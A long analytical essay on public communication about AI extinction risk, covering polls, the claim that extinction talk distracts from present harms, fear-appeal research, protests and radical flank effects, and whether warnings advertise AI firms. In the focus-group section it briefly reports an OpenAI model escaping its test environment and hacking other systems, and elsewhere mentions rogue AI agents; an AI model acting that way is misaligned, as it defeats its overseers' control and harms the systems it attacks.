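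A rise between two such polls could still have causes other than the warnings. Quinnipiac's release mentions reports of rogue AI agents, which could have affected opinion directly, and some of the people giving warnings were reacting to the same incidents. Data centres were also an issue in several midterm races. Researchers would need to know whether opinion changed more among people who had heard the warnings than among those who had not. Even then, people who follow AI news differ from people who don't, and may have been growing more worried anyway. Only randomly choosing who sees a warning removes this problem, but participants in such an experiment read a few paragraphs on a screen rather than a month of headlines.

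Finally, the change would have to last. Concern in YouGov's series was ten points lower at the end of 2024 than in April 2023, despite eminent scientists' warnings in between. A poll asking the same question in early 2027, after news coverage had faded, would be better evidence of the September warnings' effect than all the polls taken that month.

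## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The *distraction hypothesis* is the claim that attention to extinction reduces concern or action about present harms. Critics of the extinction framing have made it since 2023, often as if it were obvious. It is a factual claim, though, and researchers have now tested parts of it. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. People and institutions have a limited amount of attention.
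2. Talk of extinction takes up some of it.
3. That attention would otherwise have gone to present harms.
4. Governments, companies and researchers do less about those harms as a result.

Almost everyone accepts that attention is limited and that talk of extinction uses some of it. They disagree mostly about what that attention would otherwise have gone to. Someone who reads an article about rogue AI might otherwise have read about facial recognition, or about something unrelated to AI, such as football. Reading about one danger of AI could even make people more interested in the others.

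### The argument from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of language models. Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, writing that "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They listed harms that the letter had left out, including the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power among a few people. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the statement, as saying, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

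Others soon repeated the argument. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes an editorial in *Nature* that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said in 2024 that a focus on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". A committee of Britain's House of Lords took a milder view, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. It did not rule out catastrophe, but thought apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyber attacks and disinformation.

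The argument returned in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. She called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Her argument does not depend on the executives being insincere or on companies profiting from such talk.

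Two months later, Silva (2026) applied the argument to institutions in *Whose Safety?*. Silva argues that money and political influence have made AI safety the dominant way to assess AI, at the expense of work on harms such as racism. The paper cites a 2023 interview in which Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, answered a question about dangers such as biometric surveillance by saying that once we are all extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". So some people who warn of extinction do rank present harms far below it, but this doesn't show whether their audiences do too.

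### What extinction headlines do to readers

The best evidence on individual readers comes from three survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people through the online platform Prolific, and nobody took part twice. They surveyed 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June. They preregistered all three studies, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them later to suit the results.

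Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. The first group's headlines were about existential threats, the second's about immediate harms and the third's about AI's benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI. *Capability* was how likely they thought AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it, *likelihood* was how likely the outcome was within ten years, and *impact* was how significant it would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. The adjusted P value accounts for the large number of hypotheses, and researchers conventionally treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

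| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
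| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they had distracted readers, they would have reduced worry about present harms, but six of the seven estimated effects on that worry were positive. Most of the six are too uncertain to show that the headlines increased worry, although the February experiment did find an increase.

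The exception is the rated impact of present harms, the measure on which a believer in distraction would most expect a fall. Next to human extinction, a biased hiring program may seem just as likely as before but less important. In May, the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact by 0.42 points out of ten, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. The fall did not recur in a larger sample in June. The June figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall of even a quarter of a point is unlikely. However, half of the May participants were British, and each participant in May rated one present harm rather than all of them, so the two experiments are not fully comparable.

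Even after reading about extinction, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. They rated the two about equally for impact, which is odd if they took extinction literally, and suggests that a ten-point scale cannot separate a very bad outcome from the worst possible one. The higher likelihood ratings don't necessarily mean that participants thought present harms mattered more, since bias and misinformation already exist.

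In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones. The experiments support that, but they can't show what happens to people who hear about extinction every week for years. Nobody seems to have run an experiment with repeated exposure, and by 2024 even the control group had lived through a year of public warnings.

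Comparing readers of extinction headlines with people who read nothing also can't show whether extinction coverage distracts by displacing articles about present harms, as it could. If an editor has room for one article about AI and chooses extinction over bias, her readers may worry about bias as much as before, but less than they would have if she had run the article on bias.

Ratings of risk also do not show what people would do. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development and to rate the importance of other social issues, but their published test of the distraction hypothesis uses only the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, concludes that the experiments are evidence against the idea that talk of extinction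 distracts individuals, but that whether it diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention is still an open question.

### Space in the news

Extinction has been a small part of news coverage of AI's harms. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used an AI model to sort 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that described negative effects of AI. The articles appeared between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the warnings of 2023. About half (50.6%) covered societal risks such as job loss and political manipulation, and 32.9% covered legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Existential risks, which included loss of control over AI, appeared in 7.2%.

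Some of the 7.2% of articles on existential risk also covered present harms, since an article could fall into several categories. Even if every article on existential risk had displaced one on a present harm, the loss would have been about one article in fourteen. The true share could be somewhat higher, since the model missed some cases that human coders found, and the researchers could not collect articles behind paywalls. They also gave a front-page story the same weight as a short item.

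Much of the opposition to data centres concerns environmental harms, but these appeared in only 1.9% of the articles, about a quarter as many as existential risks. This result fits Lennard's complaint better, though coverage of extinction may not be the reason, since articles about jobs and elections were far more numerous and competed for the same space.

These figures cover the whole period at once, so they can't show whether coverage of present harms fell when coverage of extinction rose. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second analysis of six countries by the same team, can't show this either, because it groups stories about extinction with stories about ordinary failures, such as chatbots whose safeguards break easily. A test of displacement in the news would need to follow both subjects month by month, and no published content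 analysis seems to have done this.

### Research and grants

Research on AI safety has grown much faster than research on AI ethics. Silva used AI models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Between 2020 and 2025, safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 (6.4%). Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, but their share rose only from 4.6% to 6.0% because the conferences nearly tripled in size. At the general machine-learning and language-processing conferences, which are the most influential in the field, the ethics share fell to 4.2% in 2025.

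Research on AI ethics has therefore grown more slowly than research on AI safety, although the number of ethics papers has still almost quadrupled. Slower growth isn't what people usually mean by distraction, but ethics research might have grown even faster without competition from a fashionable field like safety.

Most of the safety papers were not about extinction. Nearly three-quarters dealt with how models work internally, how to attack them or how to train them to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers that Silva found over the six years were mainly about biological risk, deceptive models, tests for dangerous capabilities or keeping control of an AI that resists it. Fear of extinction may still have motivated much of the other work, though an abstract often wouldn't show this.

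Silva's strongest evidence is that only 11% of safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva counted most work on social bias as ethics, which explains part of the gap. But some papers showed that filters for toxic language, which are safety measures, disadvantage speakers of African American English, and even these papers described the problem as one of ethics. If conferences and funders come to treat "safety" as covering everything that can go wrong with AI, they could neglect such harms without meaning to.

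AI safety and AI ethics research are done largely by different people. Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one field. This makes it less likely that safety has grown by drawing established researchers away from ethics. The two fields may still compete for students, university posts and conference places.

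The gap in charitable funding is large. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main donors to AI safety, and its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. These totals are rough because some money is counted twice, many entries are guesses, and more than half of the 2026 total is a $1 billion budget that Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, has set aside for catastrophic risks in general. For comparison, Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) describes a pledge by ten American foundations to spend $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, mainly on AI's effects on work, democracy, education, culture and security.

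This gap doesn't show that one cause took money from the other. The donors are mostly different, and those who give to AI safety because they fear a catastrophe might not otherwise fund audits of hiring software. The $500 million pledge came more than two years after extinction became front-page news. In August 2023, a few months after the main warnings, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. That was more than twice its previous grant. Nobody seems to keep a full tally of spending on present harms, which also comes from governments, universities and unions, so it's unclear whether the total has kept growing.

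### Legislators and company rules

No one appears to have measured how legislators divide their time between the two kinds of risk. Swoboda and colleagues look at what politicians have done. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 when warnings of extinction were recent, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job loss. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Both examples count against the distraction hypothesis, but two politicians are a small sample, and a law's contents don't show what its drafters would have added with more time.

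Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 better supports the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. A summit has a fixed timetable, so a session on one subject does exclude another. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming rather than local air pollution. That is reasonable as long as national governments deal with the other harms.

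Companies' own rules may be the clearest case of a narrow agenda. Frontier AI companies publish safety frameworks, which specify which capabilities would require the company to add safeguards to a model or hold it back. Silva notes that these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control, and that most set no such threshold for racial discrimination. The chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI company Cohere are exceptions. This is evidence of distraction only if companies would have written binding rules on discrimination had nobody talked about extinction, and they might equally have written no frameworks at all.

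### Do worries about AI reinforce one another?

The rival view is that concerns about AI are *complements*, meaning that concern about one risk tends to increase concern about others. A person who learns that developers can't reliably control their models has a new reason to worry about both a biased medical program and a rogue superintelligence. Many remedies, such as independent audits, disclosure rules and liability for damage, would also help against both. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, written by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

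Even Gebru and her co-authors gave this view some support in their 2023 reply to the pause letter. They agreed with the letter that people need ways to tell synthetic media from real media, and that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI alone. Arvind Narayanan, who helped to develop the normal-technology framing, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about distraction. He now thought that campaigners on ethics and on safety had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

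Swoboda and colleagues give the fullest philosophical analysis of the distraction argument. In their reconstruction, extinction talk attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. Together these effects supposedly draw action away from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They argue, for example, that executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down, so their prominence in AI needs no special explanation. They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported". One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Several of their replies also offer a plausible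 alternative explanation without showing that it is correct.

They also concede that the two concerns sometimes compete. Somebody worried about present harms might want developers to focus on removing bias and abuse from training data, which somebody worried about superintelligence might consider useless. The two concerns can therefore compete for funding even if they reinforce each other in public opinion.

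Part of the original complaint is about responsibility rather than attention. Gebru and her co-authors objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes AI seem to act on its own, when responsibility belongs to the companies that build it. Readers could worry more about every harm from AI and still blame the wrong party. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not test whether such talk shifts blame, and according to the review of research on treating AI as human, the effect of such language on these debates needs further study.

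### Which premises survive

People's attention is limited, but the amount they give to AI has grown greatly since 2022. Talk of extinction takes up some of that attention, though its share of AI news was modest up to 2024.

The evidence suggests that talk of extinction does not draw individual readers' attention away from present harms, at least over a short period. There is little sign that it diverts grants or news coverage from them either, though the data are too poor to rule this out. Distraction is most plausible where covering one topic directly excludes another, as on a summit's timetable.

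The distraction argument's least supported premise is that talk of extinction reduces action on present harms. The largest setback to rules on present harms came when President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, including its provisions on bias and fraud. Distraction does not explain that decision, because Trump dismisses warnings about existential risk.

Lennard's examples could provide a better test than any now available. If the warnings of September 2026 distracted the public, campaigns against data centres and classroom AI should have lost support in the following months, compared with similar campaigns unrelated to AI.

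## Whether frightening messages lead people to act

Hoes and Gilardi's headlines made readers think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but people who warn of extinction usually also want their audience to act, by signing petitions, writing to politicians, marching or voting differently. Psychologists use the term *fear appeal* for a message that describes a threat in order to change behaviour. They have studied fear appeals for about seventy years, mostly in campaigns about smoking, driving and disease.

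### From fear to action or denial

The best-known account of how fear appeals work is the *extended parallel process model*, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, people who receive a frightening message make two judgements.

1. They judge the threat, asking how bad it would be (*severity*) and how likely it is to happen to them (*susceptibility*). If the threat seems small, they ignore the message.
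2. If the threat seems large, they become afraid and judge their *efficacy*, which is the belief that a recommended action would work and that one can carry it out.

Their response depends on the second judgement. People who feel able to reduce the danger take the recommended action, which Witte called danger control. People who feel threatened but helpless instead control their fear. *From Emotion to Expression* (2026), a review of research on fear in language, describes them as denying or avoiding the message.

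Suppose a nurse reads that AI may kill everyone, and the article ends there. The threat could not be more severe. If she doubts that it will happen, she ignores it. If she believes it, she looks for something she can do and finds nothing, because a few companies she has no connection with are building the technology. The model predicts that she will then stop reading about AI, or dismiss the warning on the grounds that people have always predicted the end of the world.

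Suppose an article about AI risk tells a reader that her representative will soon vote on a bill requiring independent tests of the most powerful models, and gives the office's telephone number. She can make the call, but she may doubt that it would help, because one call rarely changes a vote and one country's law does not bind another's companies. Campaigners against extinction therefore have a harder job than health campaigners in persuading people that the recommended action would work. A vaccine protects the person who has it even if nobody else is vaccinated, whereas people can't protect themselves individually from a superintelligence. Those who put the odds of catastrophe at 99% make the job harder still, because odds that high make the threat seem greater but also make any action seem futile.

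### Evidence from health and climate campaigns

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The average effect of fear appeals across attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.29 standard deviations (*d*), which means that a typical person who received a fear appeal scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

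| Type of fear appeal | Average effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
| With a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Without one | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommending a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommending a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| Stressing severity and susceptibility | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |
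| Stressing severity only | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |

Efficacy statements roughly doubled the effect, as Witte's model would suggest. But messages without them still worked a little on average, which counts against the stronger prediction that frightening people without offering a remedy will backfire. A warning about extinction with no request might therefore do some good, though probably less than a warning with one. The best request would be for something people need to do only once.

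Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages stressing only severity changed attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour. Warnings that AI could kill everyone may often be of this kind, because "everyone" includes the reader without making her feel personally at risk. They also found that very frightening messages were no more or less effective than moderately frightening ones in the 21 samples that allowed a comparison. If that holds for AI, a speaker gains little by saying "everyone will die" instead of "millions could die".

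About four-fifths of the samples concerned health. Only 13 concerned the environment or society, and their average effect was 0.24, with a wide margin of error. More than half of all the samples consisted of university students. The comparisons in the table are also between different studies, so messages with efficacy statements may have worked better for reasons other than those statements.

Some researchers still doubt that fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-old dispute in which critics argue that such messages provoke defensive reactions and succeed only in rare cases. In one experiment described in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Evidence on real behaviour is also scarce. Of the 54 articles in *Message Effectiveness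 of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review, only one measured what people did, and it found that adding a fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccination.

Climate change resembles AI risk more closely than tetanus does, because no individual can prevent it alone. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries, while a control group read a literary passage. Participants said what they believed, which policies they supported and whether they would share a fact about climate change on social media. They could then do up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers paid to have a tree planted for each page completed.

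Messages designed to provoke negative emotions increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other approach. None of the eleven approaches increased tree planting, and this one appeared to reduce it. Fear may have discouraged effort, but Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that participants may have run out of patience, because the approaches that reduced planting also took the longest to complete. When the researchers adjusted for time, five other approaches seemed to increase planting, while some of the negative effects remained. The safest lesson for campaigners is that shares on social media are a poor guide to how much work people will do.

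Fear was more effective when participants imagined a future they could still prevent. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 exercises or a control group. The exercise that most increased intentions to act asked people to imagine living through a bad future caused by a failure to address climate change. It also raised fear, anger and perceived risk. Writing a letter to a child they were close to, that the child would read as an adult, was almost as effective and raised hope, determination and anger.

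These results only partly support the efficacy theory. Telling participants how much particular actions would reduce emissions convinced them that the actions mattered, but did not make them more willing to act. Imagining a bad future made participants more willing to act without convincing them that the actions mattered. Sinclair and colleagues measured only intentions, so they can't show whether anyone in either group later drove less or gave money.

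### Tests of messages about AI

The most detailed comparison of AI messages is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). On 20 and 21 October 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the ones most and least likely to make them take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

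Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by the three about children, which scored similarly. Existential risk scored lowest overall. The abstract overstates this result by calling existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics". It was second-worst in some groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Forcing people to choose is a good way to rank messages, because respondents can't rate everything highly, but it can't show how much any message would achieve. The study had no control group that saw no message, so a warning about extinction might produce more petition signatures than no message and still rank last. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction. One badly received sentence, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the result for the whole mental health theme.

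Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why extinction scored poorly. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and they engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they have not tested these explanations on AI. The first looks weakest, because messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well even though those weapons also kill huge numbers of people. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found no consistent difference between fear appeals that mentioned death and those that did not.

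Unfamiliarity fits the results better. People have seen photographs of Hiroshima, and many know somebody who has lost a job, but nobody has seen an AI take over. However, "personal experience" can't mean only danger to oneself, since the messages about children were also the second favourite among people without children.

A larger British experiment had a similar result. The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that in March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. In this preregistered trial, extinction was the least mobilising subject, scoring 14 out of 100. Extinction therefore came last in two studies done in different countries with different methods, though both recorded only what people said they would do.

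Messages about jobs may lead few people to act, even though they ranked as the most persuasive of six. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat as political, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a survey experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who gave people forecasts that transformative AI would arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. The earlier dates made respondents slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets.

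Campaigners can combine several themes in one message. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the opinion-research firm Engagious, reports on focus groups in July and August 2026 that tracked people's reactions to messages as they heard them. The argument for safety rules that worked with conservative and liberal men and women started with current problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, before turning to future catastrophe. Hearing first about a machine out of control may make a larger disaster easier to imagine. Focus groups are small, though, and a favourable reaction doesn't show that listeners would act, for example by calling Congress.

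Campaigns that lead with nearer harms may win only narrow measures. Parents alarmed about chatbots, for example, may be satisfied with an age limit, which would do nothing about superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want governments to address catastrophic risks too, concede this. They hope campaigners will direct anger about a particular harm towards general measures, such as independent audits and safety tests before release.

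### An audience at Harvard

These messages were all short, and a longer argument might do better. The closest thing to a test of this is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin. At the event, on 11 March 2026, Soares summarised the book's case in about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections such as that models trained on human writing may understand human values better than earlier designs would have, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

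About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same anonymous questions before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because respondents chose from ranges up to 20 points wide, and the median could jump 20 points when a few people moved up one range. The mean rose by about six points, to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

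Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the average rise was 12 points. Among those who had heard a great deal, estimates moved by three points. None of the ten self-described experts became more worried and two became less worried, but the group is too small to show that expertise makes people less likely to be persuaded by the argument.

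The upward shift is too lopsided to be chance, but the study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the setting. People who have just spent an hour with a speaker may give the answer he hopes for, even anonymously. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left unconvinced. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later to see whether the change lasted.

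Few people lowered their estimates after the event, which counts against the idea that people generally respond to talk of extinction with denial. But people inclined to deny the danger rarely attend a talk about it, and 93% of the 89 respondents already agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards 96% agreed, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. The survey had no question about whether people intended to act.

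Researchers could have measured actions as well as opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of persuasion by AI, recorded whether participants actually signed petitions. An AI-risk experiment could do the same at little extra cost, or count how many participants contacted a politician.

### Why so few people march

In February 2026 PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning about extinction from AI, held its biggest protest so far, in London. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* puts the turnout at around 300 and reports that the organisers called the protest a major step forward. Worry about AI is common in Britain, but the turnout was equivalent to fewer than one in 150,000 British adults.

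Several things could explain the gap. Many people who tell a pollster that extinction is "somewhat likely" may not believe it firmly enough to join a protest. Even firm believers may give AI a low priority, as most American voters who expect extinction do. They may also think that marching would change nothing, or leave it to others because they would benefit from a prevented catastrophe whether or not they had marched. A simpler possibility is that nobody asked them to march. Public protests about catastrophic risk from AI began only in 2023, and the groups behind them have had little time to build the local branches and alliances with other organisations that bring people to a march.

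Local campaigns against data centres help to narrow down the possible explanations. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a catalogue of campaigns against AI systems, describes how public pressure in Peculiar, Missouri, led the town's aldermen to remove data centres from its permitted land uses in October 2024, effectively ending a proposed project. Residents could also have left the work to their neighbours, but they were asking for one decision from officials they could meet, in a town small enough for a few dozen people to make a difference. The efficacy explanation would predict that people act in these conditions, but the case also fits the view that people act on harms close to home, since a data centre affects those who live near it. A campaign about extinction with an equally specific and winnable demand would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

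Low turnout is weak evidence that the extinction framing in particular fails, because nearly every cause has far more sympathisers than activists. Sinclair and colleagues note that about 72% of Americans believe the climate is changing and that many of them do nothing about it. A fair comparison would need another young movement with similar money and staff but a less frightening message.

Campaigns can also have an effect without marches. The 2023 pause letter, which needed only signatures, did not produce a pause, but *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* credits it with prompting discussion of regulation and safety audits. The catalogue also includes a hunger strike against Anthropic by Guido Reichstadter, who demanded that the company pause its work towards human-level AI until safety rules were in place. One determined person can get attention that 300 marchers can't, though that attention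 doesn't always win support.

### The radical flank effect

Extreme activists can change how the public sees moderate ones, which sociologists call the *radical flank effect*. The effect is positive when moderates seem more reasonable by comparison and gain support, and negative when the public blames the whole movement for what its most extreme members do.

Evidence from other movements tends to suggest that radical groups increase support for moderate ones, at least when protest is non-violent. In experiments that the sociologist Brent Simpson and colleagues published in 2022, support for a moderate group rose when a more radical group in the same movement used extreme tactics, but not when it made extreme demands. After the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in late 2022, the share of Britons who supported the milder Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to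 52.9%, although there was no comparison group to rule out other causes.

Radical tactics usually reduce support for the group that uses them. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments in which people felt less connected to extreme protesters and supported their group less. In one of them, though, people who read about an extreme protest were more concerned about climate change, and more inclined to act, than people who read about a moderate one. Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support* reports that the presence of a radical group made no significant difference to how far people identified with the main group, and that the radicals lost support when people could compare them with moderates. The loss was greatest among people who already sympathised with the cause.

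No published experiment seems to have tested the effect with AI protest groups. *Go Mobilize*, an essay on the lessons of Europe's late-1990s protests against genetically modified crops, noted that no significant research had been done on whether AI protests work at all.

Most people who warn of extinction from AI make an extreme demand, that a whole industry halt, but use mild tactics such as writing books, signing letters and holding legal marches. If Simpson's results on the difference between demands and tactics carry over to AI, calls for a ban on superintelligence would do little to make mandatory safety testing look moderate, though a hunger strike or a blockade might.

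A positive effect also requires the public to see moderates as a separate group. Opponents of regulation can prevent this by calling everyone concerned about AI a doomer, including moderates like Gary Marcus. The more people use the word this way, the more likely moderates are to share the blame for a blockade.

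## Whether warnings work as advertising, and whether they wear out

Critics often say that warnings of extinction advertise the companies that build AI, and that the public has heard so many warnings that it will stop listening. Both complaints would undermine the audience's trust, which the people who give the warnings depend on.

### Motive, profit and regulation

The complaint about advertising runs together three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

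| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The speakers do not believe their warnings | Private messages that contradict public ones | The same views before they had anything to sell, or sacrifices made in order to speak |
| Warnings raise a company's value, whatever the speaker's motive | Investment, sales or job applications that rise after a warning, compared with similar firms | No rise, or a fall |
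| Companies warn in order to secure rules that only large firms can meet | Lobbying for rules that cost small rivals most | Lobbying for rules that exempt small rivals |

Whether a warning is sincere doesn't determine whether it raises a company's value. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), despite its title, grants that the insiders who issue warnings do so in good faith.

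None of these claims, if true, would make AI safe. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the complaint in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It*. They say that if executives profit from a warning, that is slight evidence about how far to trust them, but not about how a superintelligence would behave. The logic is sound, but most people can't assess the technical arguments themselves and have to rely on someone who can, so for them a speaker's motive is relevant evidence.

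### Do the speakers believe it?

The warnings of September 2026 began when a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a post on X that drew more than 115 million views. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his equity would have vested. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion that May. Coxon still has a financial interest in AI because he owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. But he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, so it seems unlikely that he was trying to protect that investment.

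Others have also given up jobs or risked money to speak out. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk more freely about the dangers. *AI CEOs are not saying it's dangerous just to hype their*, a forum post that collects objections to the advertising theory, cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who was prepared to lose millions of dollars of OpenAI equity. Gary Marcus considers extinction very unlikely, but he wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that Coxon's posts were useful because they showed what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking.

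These cases concern researchers, and their bosses could be less sincere. In 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman said that superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity, so he did not invent the idea to sell the company's products. *If Anyone Builds It* notes, however, that when he addressed Congress in 2023, he left out extinction and listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity. This suggests that he adapts his message to his audience, but if he were using extinction as a sales pitch, he would hardly have left it out when addressing his largest audience up to then.

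People with no AI products to sell have given similar warnings. In 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices large companies, put the chance that AI kills everyone at "maybe, like, 15 percent". Such examples are a problem for the claim, in the subtitle of the science writer Philip Ball's article *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), that the extinction story is "imposed by the AI industry itself". Ball's own history of the idea includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company.

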